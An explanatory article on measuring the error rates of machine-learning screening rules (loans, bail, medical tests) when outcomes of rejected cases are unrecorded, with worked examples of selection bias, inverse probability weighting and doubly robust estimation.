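# Evaluating machine-learning screening rules when the outcomes of rejected cases are unknown

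## Screening rules and the outcomes their records leave out

A screening rule accepts or rejects each case from its recorded features, usually by comparing a risk score with a cutoff. Banks use such rules to decide who gets a loan, courts who gets bail, employers who gets an interview, and hospitals who gets a medical test. In the machine-learning version, a program uses the features and outcomes of past cases to find a formula that predicts the outcome from the features. Before anyone relies on the formula, someone has to measure how often it is wrong, and the obvious data to use are the records of those same past cases.

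A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A new screening rule will have to judge both kinds of applicant. Machine-learning researchers call this situation selective labels. A label is the recorded outcome that a program learns to predict, and the past decision determines whether a case has one.

### One loan application

In an invented example, an applicant asks a lender for 8,000 euros over three years. Her form and credit report supply the recorded features: income, existing debts, four years in the same job, and two late card payments last year. From these, the lender's model calculates a score of 0.26, its estimate of the probability that she would default. The cutoff is 0.20, so the rule rejects her. If she had scored 0.14, the lender would have made the loan, and three years later its records would show whether she had defaulted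 or repaid in full.

A rejected applicant's row in the loan file holds features, a score and a decision, but no outcome. The lender has features for everyone because it needs them to decide, whereas only a loan that was made can default. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that a bank sees an outcome only if it approves the applicant and the applicant then takes the terms on offer. "Accepted" in a loan file therefore covers both the bank's choice and the applicant's.

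In their notation, X stands for the recorded features. D is the past decision, with D = 1 for an accepted case and D = 0 for a rejected one. Y* is the outcome, with Y* = 1 for a bad one (here, default) and Y* = 0 for a good one. Every case has a Y*. For a rejected case, it is the outcome that would have followed acceptance. For the applicant above, Y* = 1 if she would have defaulted on a three-year loan of 8,000 euros.

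The file contains Y = D × Y* rather than Y* itself. Y equals the true outcome for accepted cases and zero for all the others. A zero can therefore mean a repaid loan or no loan at all, and only D distinguishes the two. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) cites a series of medical prediction models whose developers did not make this distinction and counted every patient without a test result as healthy. If doctors test one group of patients less often than another, a model trained on such a file will underestimate illness in the less-tested group and may then recommend fewer tests for it.

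### Three error rates

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender. If all of them got their loans, 200 would default and 800 would repay. The lender is considering a new rule that would reject 140 of the 200 who would default and 160 of the 800 who would repay. The rule rejects a case when its score, s(X), is at or above the cutoff, τ.

The true positive rate is the share of cases with a bad outcome that the rule would reject, P(s(X) ≥ τ | Y* = 1). In the example it is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

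The false positive rate, P(s(X) ≥ τ | Y* = 0), is the share of cases with a good outcome that the rule would reject. Here the rule rejects 160 of the 800 people who would have repaid, or 20%.

The failure rate is the share of all cases that the rule would accept and that would then turn out badly, P(s(X) < τ, Y* = 1). If the rule accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of those 700 would default, the failure rate is 60/1,000, or 6%. Dividing by the 700 accepted applicants instead gives about 8.6%. Published figures may use either denominator, so comparing them requires knowing which one each figure uses.

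All three definitions use Y*, but the lender has only Y. Calculating the true and false positive rates requires the outcome of every applicant, because their denominators are the numbers of applicants who would default and who would repay. The failure rate requires outcomes only for people the new rule would accept. The lender could calculate it from its own records if past loan officers had accepted all of those people, but the outcome is unknown for any of them the officers rejected.

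D is also distinct from the rule's verdict. D records a past decision, often made by a person who had more information than the form contained. The rule's verdict is a calculation that anyone can run on every row of the file, whatever happened to the applicant at the time.

### What the past decisions depended on

Since the gap comes from past decisions, every method for dealing with it starts from some view of how people made them.

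The acceptance probability is the chance that past decision-makers accepted a case with given recorded features, P(D = 1 | X = x). If the lender accepted 60 of every 100 past applicants with a middling income and one late payment, the acceptance probability for that kind of applicant is 60%. Statisticians call this probability the propensity score. The file holds X and D for every past applicant, so the lender can estimate the score without knowing any outcomes.

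With it, one can say exactly what is missing. The default risk of this kind of applicant is an average of two risks:

P(Y* = 1 | X = x) = P(D = 1 | X = x) × P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x) + P(D = 0 | X = x) × P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x)

Suppose a lender accepts 60% of applicants of one kind, and 10% of those accepted default. If the rejected applicants would also have defaulted 10% of the time, the risk for all applicants of that kind is 10%. If they would have defaulted 30% of the time, it is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. The lender's records would be the same in both cases. Another million applications would make the estimates of the 60% and the 10% more precise, but the default rate for rejected applicants would remain just as unknown.

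Selection on recorded features is an assumption used to estimate how rejected cases would have turned out. It holds that accepted and rejected cases with the same recorded features have the same risk. For example, it implies that among applicants with a middling income and one late payment, those the lender rejected would have defaulted at the same rate as those it accepted. Other authors call this assumption "unconfoundedness", "selection on observables" or "missing at random". The lender cannot check it against its records, because the rejected applicants never received the loans.

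Accepted and rejected cases with the same recorded features can have different average outcomes because of hidden information, meaning anything that influenced the past decision, is related to the outcome and is missing from the records. For example, a loan officer hears that an applicant's employer is about to close, turns him down, and records only his income and debts. Information causes this problem only if it meets all three conditions. If an officer rejects people by tossing a coin, the result of the toss may be missing from the file, but it does no harm because it is unrelated to default. An illness that nobody at the bank knew about is also harmless here, because it is related to default but did not affect the decision. Rambachan and colleagues think hidden information is likely in both lending and bail, since judges, and applicants weighing an offer, act on private knowledge that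 the recorded features do not fully capture.

Overlap is the condition that every kind of case had some chance of being accepted in the past. If a lender never lent to anyone under 21, its file holds no repayment history for that age group. Chang and Wiens observe that threshold decisions, such as testing all patients with certain symptoms and no others, leave gaps of this kind in the data.

Settings that avoid one of these two difficulties tend to have the other. Human decision-makers who use their judgement give nearly everyone some chance of approval, but they also use information missing from the records. If a lender has strictly applied a cutoff to recorded features for ten years, its own decisions involve no hidden information, but there is no overlap above the cutoff because it approved no one there. Replacing an old automated rule with a new one is therefore not obviously easier to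 evaluate than replacing a loan officer.

### Bail, hiring, medicine and child protection

The same gap occurs wherever a decision can prevent anyone from observing the later outcome. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. An employer learns how well someone does the job only after hiring her. A hospital knows whether a patient had a heart attack or an infection only if a doctor ordered the right test. A child-protection agency learns what was happening in a family mainly when a hotline worker sends an investigator. Rambachan and colleagues also include education and tax audits.

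In lending, bail and hiring, outcomes are known for the cases that somebody judged safe, whereas in medical testing and child protection they are known for the cases that somebody judged risky enough to examine further. In both groups of settings, D = 1 marks the cases with a recorded outcome. For medical testing and child protection, however, "flag" replaces "reject" in the definitions of the error rates, so the true positive rate of a testing rule is the share of ill patients whom it would send for the test.

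Machine screening is in ordinary use in these fields. The European Banking Authority (2025) lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness and assigning them credit scores among banks' uses of AI, and gives better accuracy and predictive power as the benefit. A bank that checks this only on its own borrowers is checking it on people it had already approved. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe the American company Upstart, which uses machine learning to predict whether loan applicants can repay. They also cite a 2019 count showing that more than 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use risk assessment tools before trial.

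### Four research traditions

Several fields ran into this problem separately, and each gave it a name.

Econometricians call this problem sample selection. Their standard example is wages. Surveys can record wages only for people who have jobs, so a study of how education affects pay leaves out everyone who is not working, whether by choice or not. In 1979, James Heckman treated the selection as an error in the statistical model and proposed a correction that relies on modelling who gets into the sample. In 1989, Charles Manski asked what the data can establish without any assumptions about the selection. Much of the later work on screening rules builds on one of these two approaches.

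In credit scoring, inferring how rejected applicants would have behaved is called reject inference. Lenders had a commercial reason to attempt it, since a scorecard built only on past borrowers has to score every applicant. A common practice was to estimate the default rate of rejected applicants by adjusting the rate of accepted ones by a rough factor. David Hand and William Henley expressed doubt about reject inference in the title of their 1993 paper, "Can Reject Inference Ever Work?"

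Medical statisticians measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a definitive examination such as a biopsy. Doctors mostly send patients for a biopsy when the first test looks bad, so the true condition of patients with a reassuring result usually stays unknown. The resulting error in the accuracy estimate is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

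The name "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They asked whether a predictive model makes better decisions than the people now making them, with bail as the main example. They wanted a comparison that would remain valid even if those people had used information missing from the data. The mathematics was largely that of the older fields, but the question was newer because the rule being evaluated might replace the people whose decisions had produced the data.

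The symbols vary, as do the names. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses Z for the indicator that an outcome is on record and D for the decision that an algorithm informs, while Chang and Wiens use t for "tested".

### Accuracy as a legal requirement

Hospitals, courts and banks act on error rates, and accuracy is becoming a legal requirement for some screening rules in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that can deny people a loan and software that sorts job applications as examples. The text of the Act on the Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers to design high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to declare that level, and the metrics behind it,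 in the instructions for use.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

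Article 15 does not specify whose outcomes the accuracy figure must cover. A lender could declare a figure computed only on its borrowers. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn that an assessment under the article may then be wrong, because such a figure can misstate, and possibly overstate, the system's accuracy across all the people it screens. Technical standards might settle the point, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which deals with quality management. The others are still in preparation.

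## How evaluation on accepted cases distorts error rates

A lender that tests a new rule only on its own borrowers can get error rates far from the true ones, even if its records are extensive and accurate. Suppose its new model assigns only two scores, low to 6,000 of its 10,000 past applicants and high to the other 4,000. The new rule accepts applicants with low scores and rejects those with high scores. Loan officers, who decided without the model, had accepted 5,400 of the low-scoring applicants, of whom 270 defaulted, and 1,000 of the high-scoring applicants, of whom 200 defaulted.

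| Score | Applicants | Accepted by officers | Defaulted | Repaid | Rejected by officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 5,400 | 270 | 5,130 | 600 |
| High | 4,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 3,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 6,400 | 470 | 5,930 | 3,600 |

An analyst who uses only the 6,400 loans counts 470 defaults. The new rule would have rejected 200 of those defaulters, so its true positive rate appears to be 200/470, or 42.6%. It would also have rejected 800 of the 5,930 borrowers who repaid, which gives a false positive rate of 13.5%. By these figures, the rule rejects few good customers but misses more than half of the defaulters, so a manager might well drop it.

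### Worlds A and B

Nothing in the file settles how the 3,600 rejected applicants would have behaved. Two possibilities are enough to show what difference it makes.

In World A, rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rates as accepted applicants with the same score, 5% for low scores and 20% for high ones. That adds 30 defaults among the 600 rejected low scorers and 600 among the 3,000 rejected high scorers. In total, 1,100 of the 10,000 applicants would default, and the new rule rejects 800 of them.

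In World B, the officers had hidden information and used it well. Of the people they rejected, 10% of the low scorers and 40% of the high scorers would have defaulted, twice the rates for accepted people with the same scores. In total, 1,730 applicants would default, and the rule rejects 1,400 of them.

| | Accepted cases only | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 42.6% | 72.7% | 80.9% |
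| False positive rate | 13.5% | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| Failure rate | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Default rate if the lender approved everyone | 7.3% | 11.0% | 17.3% |

The lender's file is identical in both scenarios. In both, the rule catches far more defaulters than the analyst thinks, but it also turns away more than twice as many good customers as the analyst thinks.

The last row of the table matters to a lender thinking of relaxing its standards. In that row, 470 of 6,400 loans went bad, so approving everyone appears to produce a default rate of 7.3%. If the lender breaks even at a default rate of 10%, approving everyone looks profitable, but it would lose money in World A and much more in World B.

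The failure rate is less sensitive to the missing outcomes, because the new rule would lend to the 6,000 low scorers and the officers had already accepted nine in ten of them. The share of the rule's loans that default is 5.0% in the records, 5.0% in World A and 5.5% in World B. A lender that only wants to know how those loans would perform therefore already has most of the data it needs. The missing outcomes matter more for working out whom the rule wrongly turns away, or what would happen under a looser policy.

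Lenders seldom find out how large the gap is. Monedo, which made small loans online in Spain, is an exception because it approved 1,967 applicants without scoring them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of this group fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had accepted in the usual way. *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* (Barakova, Glennon and Palvia), which uses a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records, also reports that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affects forecast accuracy.

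### A different mix of applicants, and hidden information

The analyst's figures are badly wrong even in World A, which has no hidden information, because the accepted applicants have a different mix of recorded features from applicants as a whole. High scorers make up 40% of all applicants but only 16% of those accepted, so the file holds too few of the people the new rule would reject. Correcting the mix alone raises the estimated true positive rate from 42.6% to 72.7%.

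Hidden information then raises it from 72.7% to 80.9%, a much smaller change. The false positive rate falls back from 36.0% to 31.4%, because some of the rejected high scorers who are good customers in World A now default. For the default rate under a policy of approving everyone, the mix accounts for 3.7 points of the error and hidden information for 6.3. Which problem should worry an analyst more therefore depends on the quantity the lender needs.

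Differences in case mix and hidden information also call for different remedies. The lender has every applicant's features, so it can correct the mix, for instance by giving more weight to accepted cases that resemble rejected ones. It cannot correct for hidden information this way, because that information is not in its records. Liu and colleagues (2026), who study trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, can determine their results exactly if they assume that selection depends only on recorded features and that there is overlap. Once they allow for a decision-maker who saw more than the records contain, they obtain only partial answers.

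A simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues shows how much the mix of accepted cases can distort error rates by itself. They simulated a population of loan applicants and used a scorecard, a model that turns an application into a risk score, to accept or reject them in batches. After each batch, they retrained the scorecard on the accepted cases. Among the 20 to 40% of applicants whom the scorecard ranked safest, the default rate was 1.4% when measured on accepted cases and 21% when measured on a fresh sample of the whole population. The rates differed because the accepted cases included no applicants in one range of a feature's values, although the population was densest there. Hidden information played no part, since the scorecard made every decision from recorded features.

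The researchers next replaced some of the scorecard's decisions with decisions based on a feature that the scorecard could not use. Evaluation on accepted cases remained misleading whatever share of decisions they replaced, with an average gap of 21 percentage points. The size of that gap is specific to their invented population, but the result shows that evaluation on accepted cases can still be misleading when a lender decides by formula.

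Hidden information can affect past decisions even when a lender decides by formula. An old scorecard may have used a feature that the lender can no longer use because of a new privacy law or a change of data supplier. That feature shaped the past decisions but is missing from the data for the new model. The same happens when staff override a scorecard. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of British applicants with a court judgment for debt, whom a lender may reject manually despite their good scores.

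### Why medical tests err in the opposite direction

Missing outcomes make both error rates look too low in the lending example, but in medicine they usually make both look too high.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In World A, the new rule rejects 800 defaulters and accepts 300, so the odds that it rejects a defaulter are 800/300, or 2.67. Among the accepted cases they are 200/270, or 0.74. What separates these figures is the officers' leniency towards each score. They accepted 25% of high scorers and 90% of low scorers, and 0.25/0.90 is 0.28, which is also 0.74 divided by 2.67. In general:

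apparent odds = true odds × (share of high-score cases with a known outcome ÷ share of low-score cases with a known outcome)

When selection depends only on recorded features, the same factor applies to people who repay, so it distorts the false positive rate in the same direction. When selection also depends on hidden information, the equation still holds, but the shares differ between defaulters and repayers, and the lender cannot calculate them.

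Loan officers mostly accept people whom a new rule would also accept, so the factor is below one and both rates come out too low. Doctors, by contrast, mostly give the definitive examination to patients whom a test flags. Broemeling's *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (2011) gives mammography and the blood test for prostate cancer as examples.

Suppose a test flags 80 of 100 ill patients and 90 of 900 healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the medical name for the true positive rate, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, is 90%. Doctors then verify all 170 flagged patients but only a tenth of the others. That tenth includes 2 of the 20 ill patients the test missed and 81 of the 810 healthy patients it cleared. Among verified patients, sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, and specificity 81/171, or 47%. The factor in the equation is ten here, because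 doctors verified flagged patients at ten times the rate of the others.

This is the verification bias that Begg and Greenes tried to correct in 1983. Two reviews, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023), conclude that verifying mainly patients who test positive overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. Pavlou and colleagues add that giving every patient the definitive examination may be clinically or ethically wrong. Few people would accept a biopsy after a reassuring scan just to improve an accuracy estimate.

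It is harder to say how often verification bias distorts published results. Stahlmann and colleagues write that most diagnostic studies drop missing and inconclusive results or handle them with simple methods that produce biased estimates. They cite a review in which 40% of studies of coronary CT scans had excluded such results. In acute care medicine, only a third of studies reported how they had handled them. These counts cover missing and inconclusive results of every kind, including failed scans, so they indicate careless handling of such results in general, not how common verification bias is.

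Bail and hiring should mostly follow the same pattern as lending, and child protection should mostly follow the same pattern as medicine. If a new rule's scores are only weakly related to past decisions, the mix of cases may distort its error rates only slightly, because the factor in the equation is then close to one.

### Narrowed scores and the AUC

Error rates depend on where the lender sets the cutoff. Analysts often use the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, to compare models without choosing a cutoff. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the lending example, the AUC is 0.65 on the accepted cases, 0.68 in World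 A and 0.75 in World B.

Selection tends to lower the AUC by cutting off part of the range of scores. Once a lender has turned away most of the clearly risky applicants, the remaining defaulters look much like the repayers, so the score separates the two groups less well. This is an example of what medical researchers call spectrum bias, in which a test performs differently on different groups of patients. Spectrum bias can also make a test look better than it is. Pavlou and colleagues point to studies that compare very ill patients with very healthy ones and leave out the doubtful cases in between.

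Accepted cases are an unreliable basis for choosing between models, because selection lowers AUC most for the model used to select them. *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, a talk by Hand and Adams (2011), works through a case with two scorecards that are equally good across the whole population. The lender has used the old one to accept and reject people, which removes all of its scores below the threshold. The new scorecard's low scores are removed only to the extent that it agrees with the old one, so it appears better when both are tested on accepted customers. In one setting, selection alone made the new scorecard's AUC 0.13 higher than the old one's when the correlation between their scores was 0.2, and 0.03 higher when the correlation was 0.8.

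Hand and Adams also found the effect in real data. From about 42,000 personal loans made by a large British bank in the 1990s, they used 20,000 to build an old model with 6 variables and a new one with 15. On the other 22,000 loans, the old model did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.681 against 0.676. They then kept only the 80% of those loans that the old model ranked safest, to represent accepted customers. On these, the new model did better, with an AUC of 0.661 against 0.633. The differences are small, and Hand and Adams offered the exercise only as an illustration. Still, a bank that trusted the comparison on accepted customers would have paid for new software and retrained its staff to use a model that was no better.

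### Why a separate test set does not help

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to train the model on part of the data and test it on the rest. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it does not correct for selection, because loan officers chose the borrowers in both sets in the same way. If the lender in the example set aside a random fifth of its 6,400 loans for testing, it would expect the new rule to reject 40 of the 94 defaulters among them, again 42.6%.

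Measuring how far such a test can mislead requires data from a lender that accepted nearly everyone. One lender did this in 1997 to learn about its whole applicant population, and Crook and Banasik (2002) used its data in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* They built an acceptance model from the Scottish applicants and used it to decide which of 9,668 English and Welsh applicants a stricter lender would have accepted. They then trained and tested repayment models as the stricter lender would have.

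With the strictest standard, which accepted only the safest fifth of applicants, the model classified 89.3% of the accepted test cases correctly, compared with 70.2% on a test set of all applicants. The study's term for this difference is "accept analysis delusion". Because 89.1% of the accepted test cases were good customers, predicting that everyone would repay would have been almost as accurate on those cases as the model was.

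The AUC also fell, from 0.865 on the accepted cases to 0.782 on all applicants. Hand and Adams's models, by contrast, did worse on accepted cases. One difference is that Hand and Adams trained their models on unselected loans, while Crook and Banasik's model was trained on only the safest fifth of applicants and had to extrapolate to the rest. This explains only a small part of the gap, since a model trained on all applicants reached just 0.805 on the same test. The main reason must have been that the accepted cases were easier to rank. Crook and Banasik had selected them with a model that used partly different variables, so the selection need not have narrowed the range of the tested model's scores very much. Luck may also have played a part, since the accepted test set contained only 70 bad customers. But the gap shrank steadily as the simulated lender accepted more applicants, down to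 0.007 at 80% acceptance, and chance alone is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

An analyst therefore cannot correct an AUC measured on accepted cases by subtracting a standard amount, since even the direction of the error varies. Kozodoi and colleagues found that such estimates at Monedo typically missed the true AUC by about 0.12, a quarter of the range between random guessing and perfect ranking. They also point out that most studies of reject inference have tested their methods only on accepted applicants, so the evidence for or against those methods has the same bias the methods are meant to correct.

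### Comparing groups that faced different standards

Regulators and auditors often want to know whether a rule makes more mistakes with one group than with another. If past decision-makers held the groups to different standards, evaluating the rule only on accepted cases distorts each group's error rates by a different amount.

Suppose the 10,000 applicants of World A are group 1, and another 10,000 with the same scores and default rates are group 2. The officers accepted 1,000 high scorers from group 1 and 2,000 from group 2. Among the accepted cases, the new rule has a false positive rate of 13.5% for group 1 and 23.8% for group 2, although the true rate is 36.0% for both. An auditor working from these records would find the rule unfair to group 2 and might ask the lender to relax its cutoff for that group, which would give a second advantage to the group the officers had already favoured.

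Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that under fairly general conditions, equalising error rates on the selected cases can leave what they call "residual unfairness" in the whole population. In a simulated loan market with 100,000 applicants, they set separate cutoffs for two groups so that creditworthy people in each would have the same chance of approval. The cutoff for the disadvantaged group was always harsher when they used only accepted applicants than when they used the full data. Past approvals in the simulation depended only on recorded features and group membership, so no hidden information was involved.

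Kallus and Zhou also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. The data cover only people whom the police stopped. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among those stopped, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that, across the whole city, it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. These city-wide estimates depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped resemble everyone else in all the other features the model used, including officers' stated reasons for suspicion. Officers chose whom to stop, so this is hard to believe, and the percentages are weaker evidence than the proof.

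Accepted cases contain no information about equality of opportunity, a common measure of fairness that requires creditworthy people in both groups to have the same chance of getting a loan. Everyone among the accepted cases got a loan, so that chance is 100% in both groups and the measured difference is always zero, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. They prove more generally that a difference of zero among accepted cases does not guarantee a difference of zero among all applicants.

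Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions can create a false difference between groups, even when the model is equally wrong about both. Suppose a lender wants to compare the repayment rates of two groups, and its model overstates the repayment rate of rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in each. If the lender rejected half of one group and a fifth of the other, the error adds 5 points to the first group's repayment rate and 2 points to the second's. The lender would then see a gap of 3 points between two groups that repay equally well. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the measured gap always includes, for each group, its rejection rate multiplied by the model's average error on its rejected members.

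## Reweighting accepted cases to represent all applicants

If a lender accepted one in four applicants of a given kind, an analyst can count each accepted one four times to represent all four. This method, called inverse probability weighting, makes the mix of accepted cases match the mix of all applicants, but the resulting error rates are right only if the accepted applicants of each kind resemble the rejected ones.

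### Weighting step by step

The analyst first estimates the acceptance probability for each kind of applicant. In the lending example, the analyst can do this by counting. Officers accepted 5,400 of the 6,000 low scorers (90%) and 1,000 of the 4,000 high scorers (25%). With dozens of features, the analyst would instead fit a model, often a logistic regression, to predict the past decision.

Each accepted case then gets a weight of one divided by its acceptance probability, so accepted low scorers get a weight of 1.11 and accepted high scorers get a weight of 4. Rejected cases get a weight of zero. The last step is to recalculate the error rates from the weighted counts.

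| Score | Acceptance probability | Weight | Defaults in the records | Weighted defaults | Repaid in the records | Weighted repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1.11 | 270 | 300 | 5,130 | 5,700 |
| High | 25% | 4 | 200 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |

The new rule rejects high scorers, so its estimated true positive rate is 800/1,100, or 72.7%, and its estimated false positive rate is 3,200/8,900, or 36.0%. Without weights, the estimates from the same loans were 42.6% and 13.5%.

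In symbols, write π₁(x) for the acceptance probability P(D = 1 | X = x), and give case i the weight wᵢ = Dᵢ/π₁(Xᵢ). Then

estimated true positive rate = (sum of wᵢYᵢ over cases the rule would reject) ÷ (sum of wᵢYᵢ over all cases)

Among applicants with features x, a share π₁(x) has D = 1, so the weights average one and the weighted cases add up to the right number of applicants. The error rates are right only if the weights also average one among the applicants who would default. Selection on recorded features guarantees this, because future defaulters and future repayers with the same features then have the same probability of acceptance.

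The estimates are exactly right in World A, where the officers had no hidden information. In World B, where they did, the true rates are 80.9% and 31.4%. Officers in World B accepted only 200 of the 1,400 high scorers who would default, so each accepted defaulter should have a weight of 7. They accepted 800 of the 2,600 who would repay, so each accepted repayer should have a weight of 3.25. The lender can calculate only the overall weight of 4, and it cannot tell which world it is in because its file is the same in both.

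A confidence interval does not help either, because the 95% interval for the true positive rate, roughly 69% to 76%, excludes the correct value in World B.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights also make an estimate less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example this is 10,000² ÷ 22,667, or about 4,410. The 6,400 loans therefore give an estimate about as precise as one from 4,410 applicants drawn at random with known outcomes. Precision falls because 1,000 high-scoring borrowers represent 4,000 applicants, so any chance excess of defaults among them is multiplied by four.

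### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes's correction for verification bias in medical tests uses the same idea. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with 500 patients who have a scan. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 prove to be ill. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, of whom 5 prove to be ill. Among biopsied patients, sensitivity appears to be 50/55, or 91%, and specificity 35/60, or 58%.

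Begg and Greenes apply the illness rate of the biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives about 67 ill patients, and an eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. Corrected sensitivity is then 67/117, or 57%, and corrected specificity is 91%. Weighting each biopsied patient by 100/75 if the scan was abnormal, or 400/40 if it was normal, produces the same numbers. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies both methods to simulated and clinical data, and the estimates agree to three decimal places. One of the datasets covers diaphanography, a test for breast cancer that shines light through the breast. Only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy, and the correction lowered the test's sensitivity from 79% to 29%. The 95% interval around the weighted estimate was 18% to 55%.

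Such wide intervals are common when few ill patients with reassuring test results have had a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers simulated a generic screening test on 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the disease, and set the true AUC at 0.750. The chance of a biopsy averaged 10%, rising from 0.6% for the lowest tenth of test results to 34% for the highest. It depended only on the test result, so the assumption behind the correction held exactly.

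Over 2,000 runs, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true value. But the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when everyone had a biopsy. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 77% of runs. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a study of 5,000 people was about as precise as one of 100.

They then varied who had a biopsy. When 60% of people had one but hardly anyone with a low test result did, the estimates were no better, ranging from 0.552 to 0.819. When only 10% had one but doctors chose people more evenly across test results, the range narrowed to between 0.677 and 0.820. Extra biopsies therefore help mainly when they include people with low test results, because the false negatives are in that group.

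A single case can greatly change a corrected figure. A published study of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test for prostate cancer reported a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60, but none of the biopsies had found cancer in a man with a PSA level below 0.9. According to Cronin and Vickers, a single cancer among the roughly 2,300 men in that range would have lowered the AUC to 0.78. A trial that took biopsies regardless of PSA level suggests that well over 100 of those men had cancer. By contrast, a study of heart scans had 32 false negatives, and having 25 or 40 instead would have changed its corrected sensitivity of 65% by only three percentage points.

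### Regression and the doubly robust estimator

Instead of weighting accepted cases, an analyst can predict the outcome of every applicant. The analyst models the default risk among accepted cases, μ₁(x) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X = x), and applies the model to rejected applicants as well. Selection on recorded features again justifies this step. In the example, μ₁ is 5% for low scorers and 20% for high scorers. Applying these rates to all 10,000 applicants gives 300 defaults among low scorers and 800 among high scorers, the same as weighting did.

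Regression and weighting are the same arithmetic when there are only two scores. With fifty features, hardly any two applicants are alike, so the analyst has to model the acceptance probability or the default risk, and either model may be wrong. If officers forgave late payments only for long-standing customers, a simple model of their decisions would miss that exception. A model of default risk is fitted to data on few risky borrowers, because the lender accepted few, but it has to predict for many risky applicants.

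The doubly robust estimator combines the two models. It replaces each applicant's outcome with

μ₁(X) + (D/π₁(X)) × (Y − μ₁(X))

D is zero for a rejected applicant, so the formula gives just the predicted risk. For an accepted applicant, it adds the prediction's error times the same weight as before. The estimated true positive rate is the sum of these values over the applicants the rule would reject, divided by their sum over all applicants. Replacing each value with one minus that value gives the estimated false positive rate.

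Suppose the default model wrongly puts high scorers' risk at 10%, predicting 400 defaults among the 4,000. It then predicts 100 defaults among the 1,000 accepted high scorers, but 200 actually defaulted. Multiplying the shortfall of 100 by the weight of 4 adds 400 defaults, which brings the total back to 800. Now suppose the default model is right but the acceptance model puts the acceptance probability at 50% instead of 25%, giving a weight of 2. The prediction errors among accepted cases add up to zero, so the correction is zero even with the wrong weight, and the total is again 800.

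If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 400 + 2 × 100 = 600. It is 200 too low because the weight is half what it should be and the predicted risk is 10 percentage points too low, and half of 10% of 4,000 is 200. Since the two models' errors multiply, the combined error is small when both are only slightly wrong. This makes it safer to use flexible machine-learning models, whose errors shrink slowly as data are added. If sixteen times as much data halves each model's error, it cuts the product to a quarter, which is also how much it cuts the error of a simple average. Analysts usually fit the models on one part of the data and calculate the estimate on another, because a model's prediction errors look too small on cases it has memorised.

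"Doubly robust" refers only to errors in the two models. Even if both models are perfect in World B, the estimator will still estimate 800 defaults among high scorers instead of 1,400. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested this in simulations, using a version of the estimator that also adjusts for moving a model to a new hospital. When a variable missing from the data affected both the outcome and the chance of observing it, every estimator they compared became more biased as the variable's influence grew. On real intensive-care records, direct weighting produced relatively wide intervals, which is the practical reason to add a default model.

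### Evaluating a child-welfare risk score

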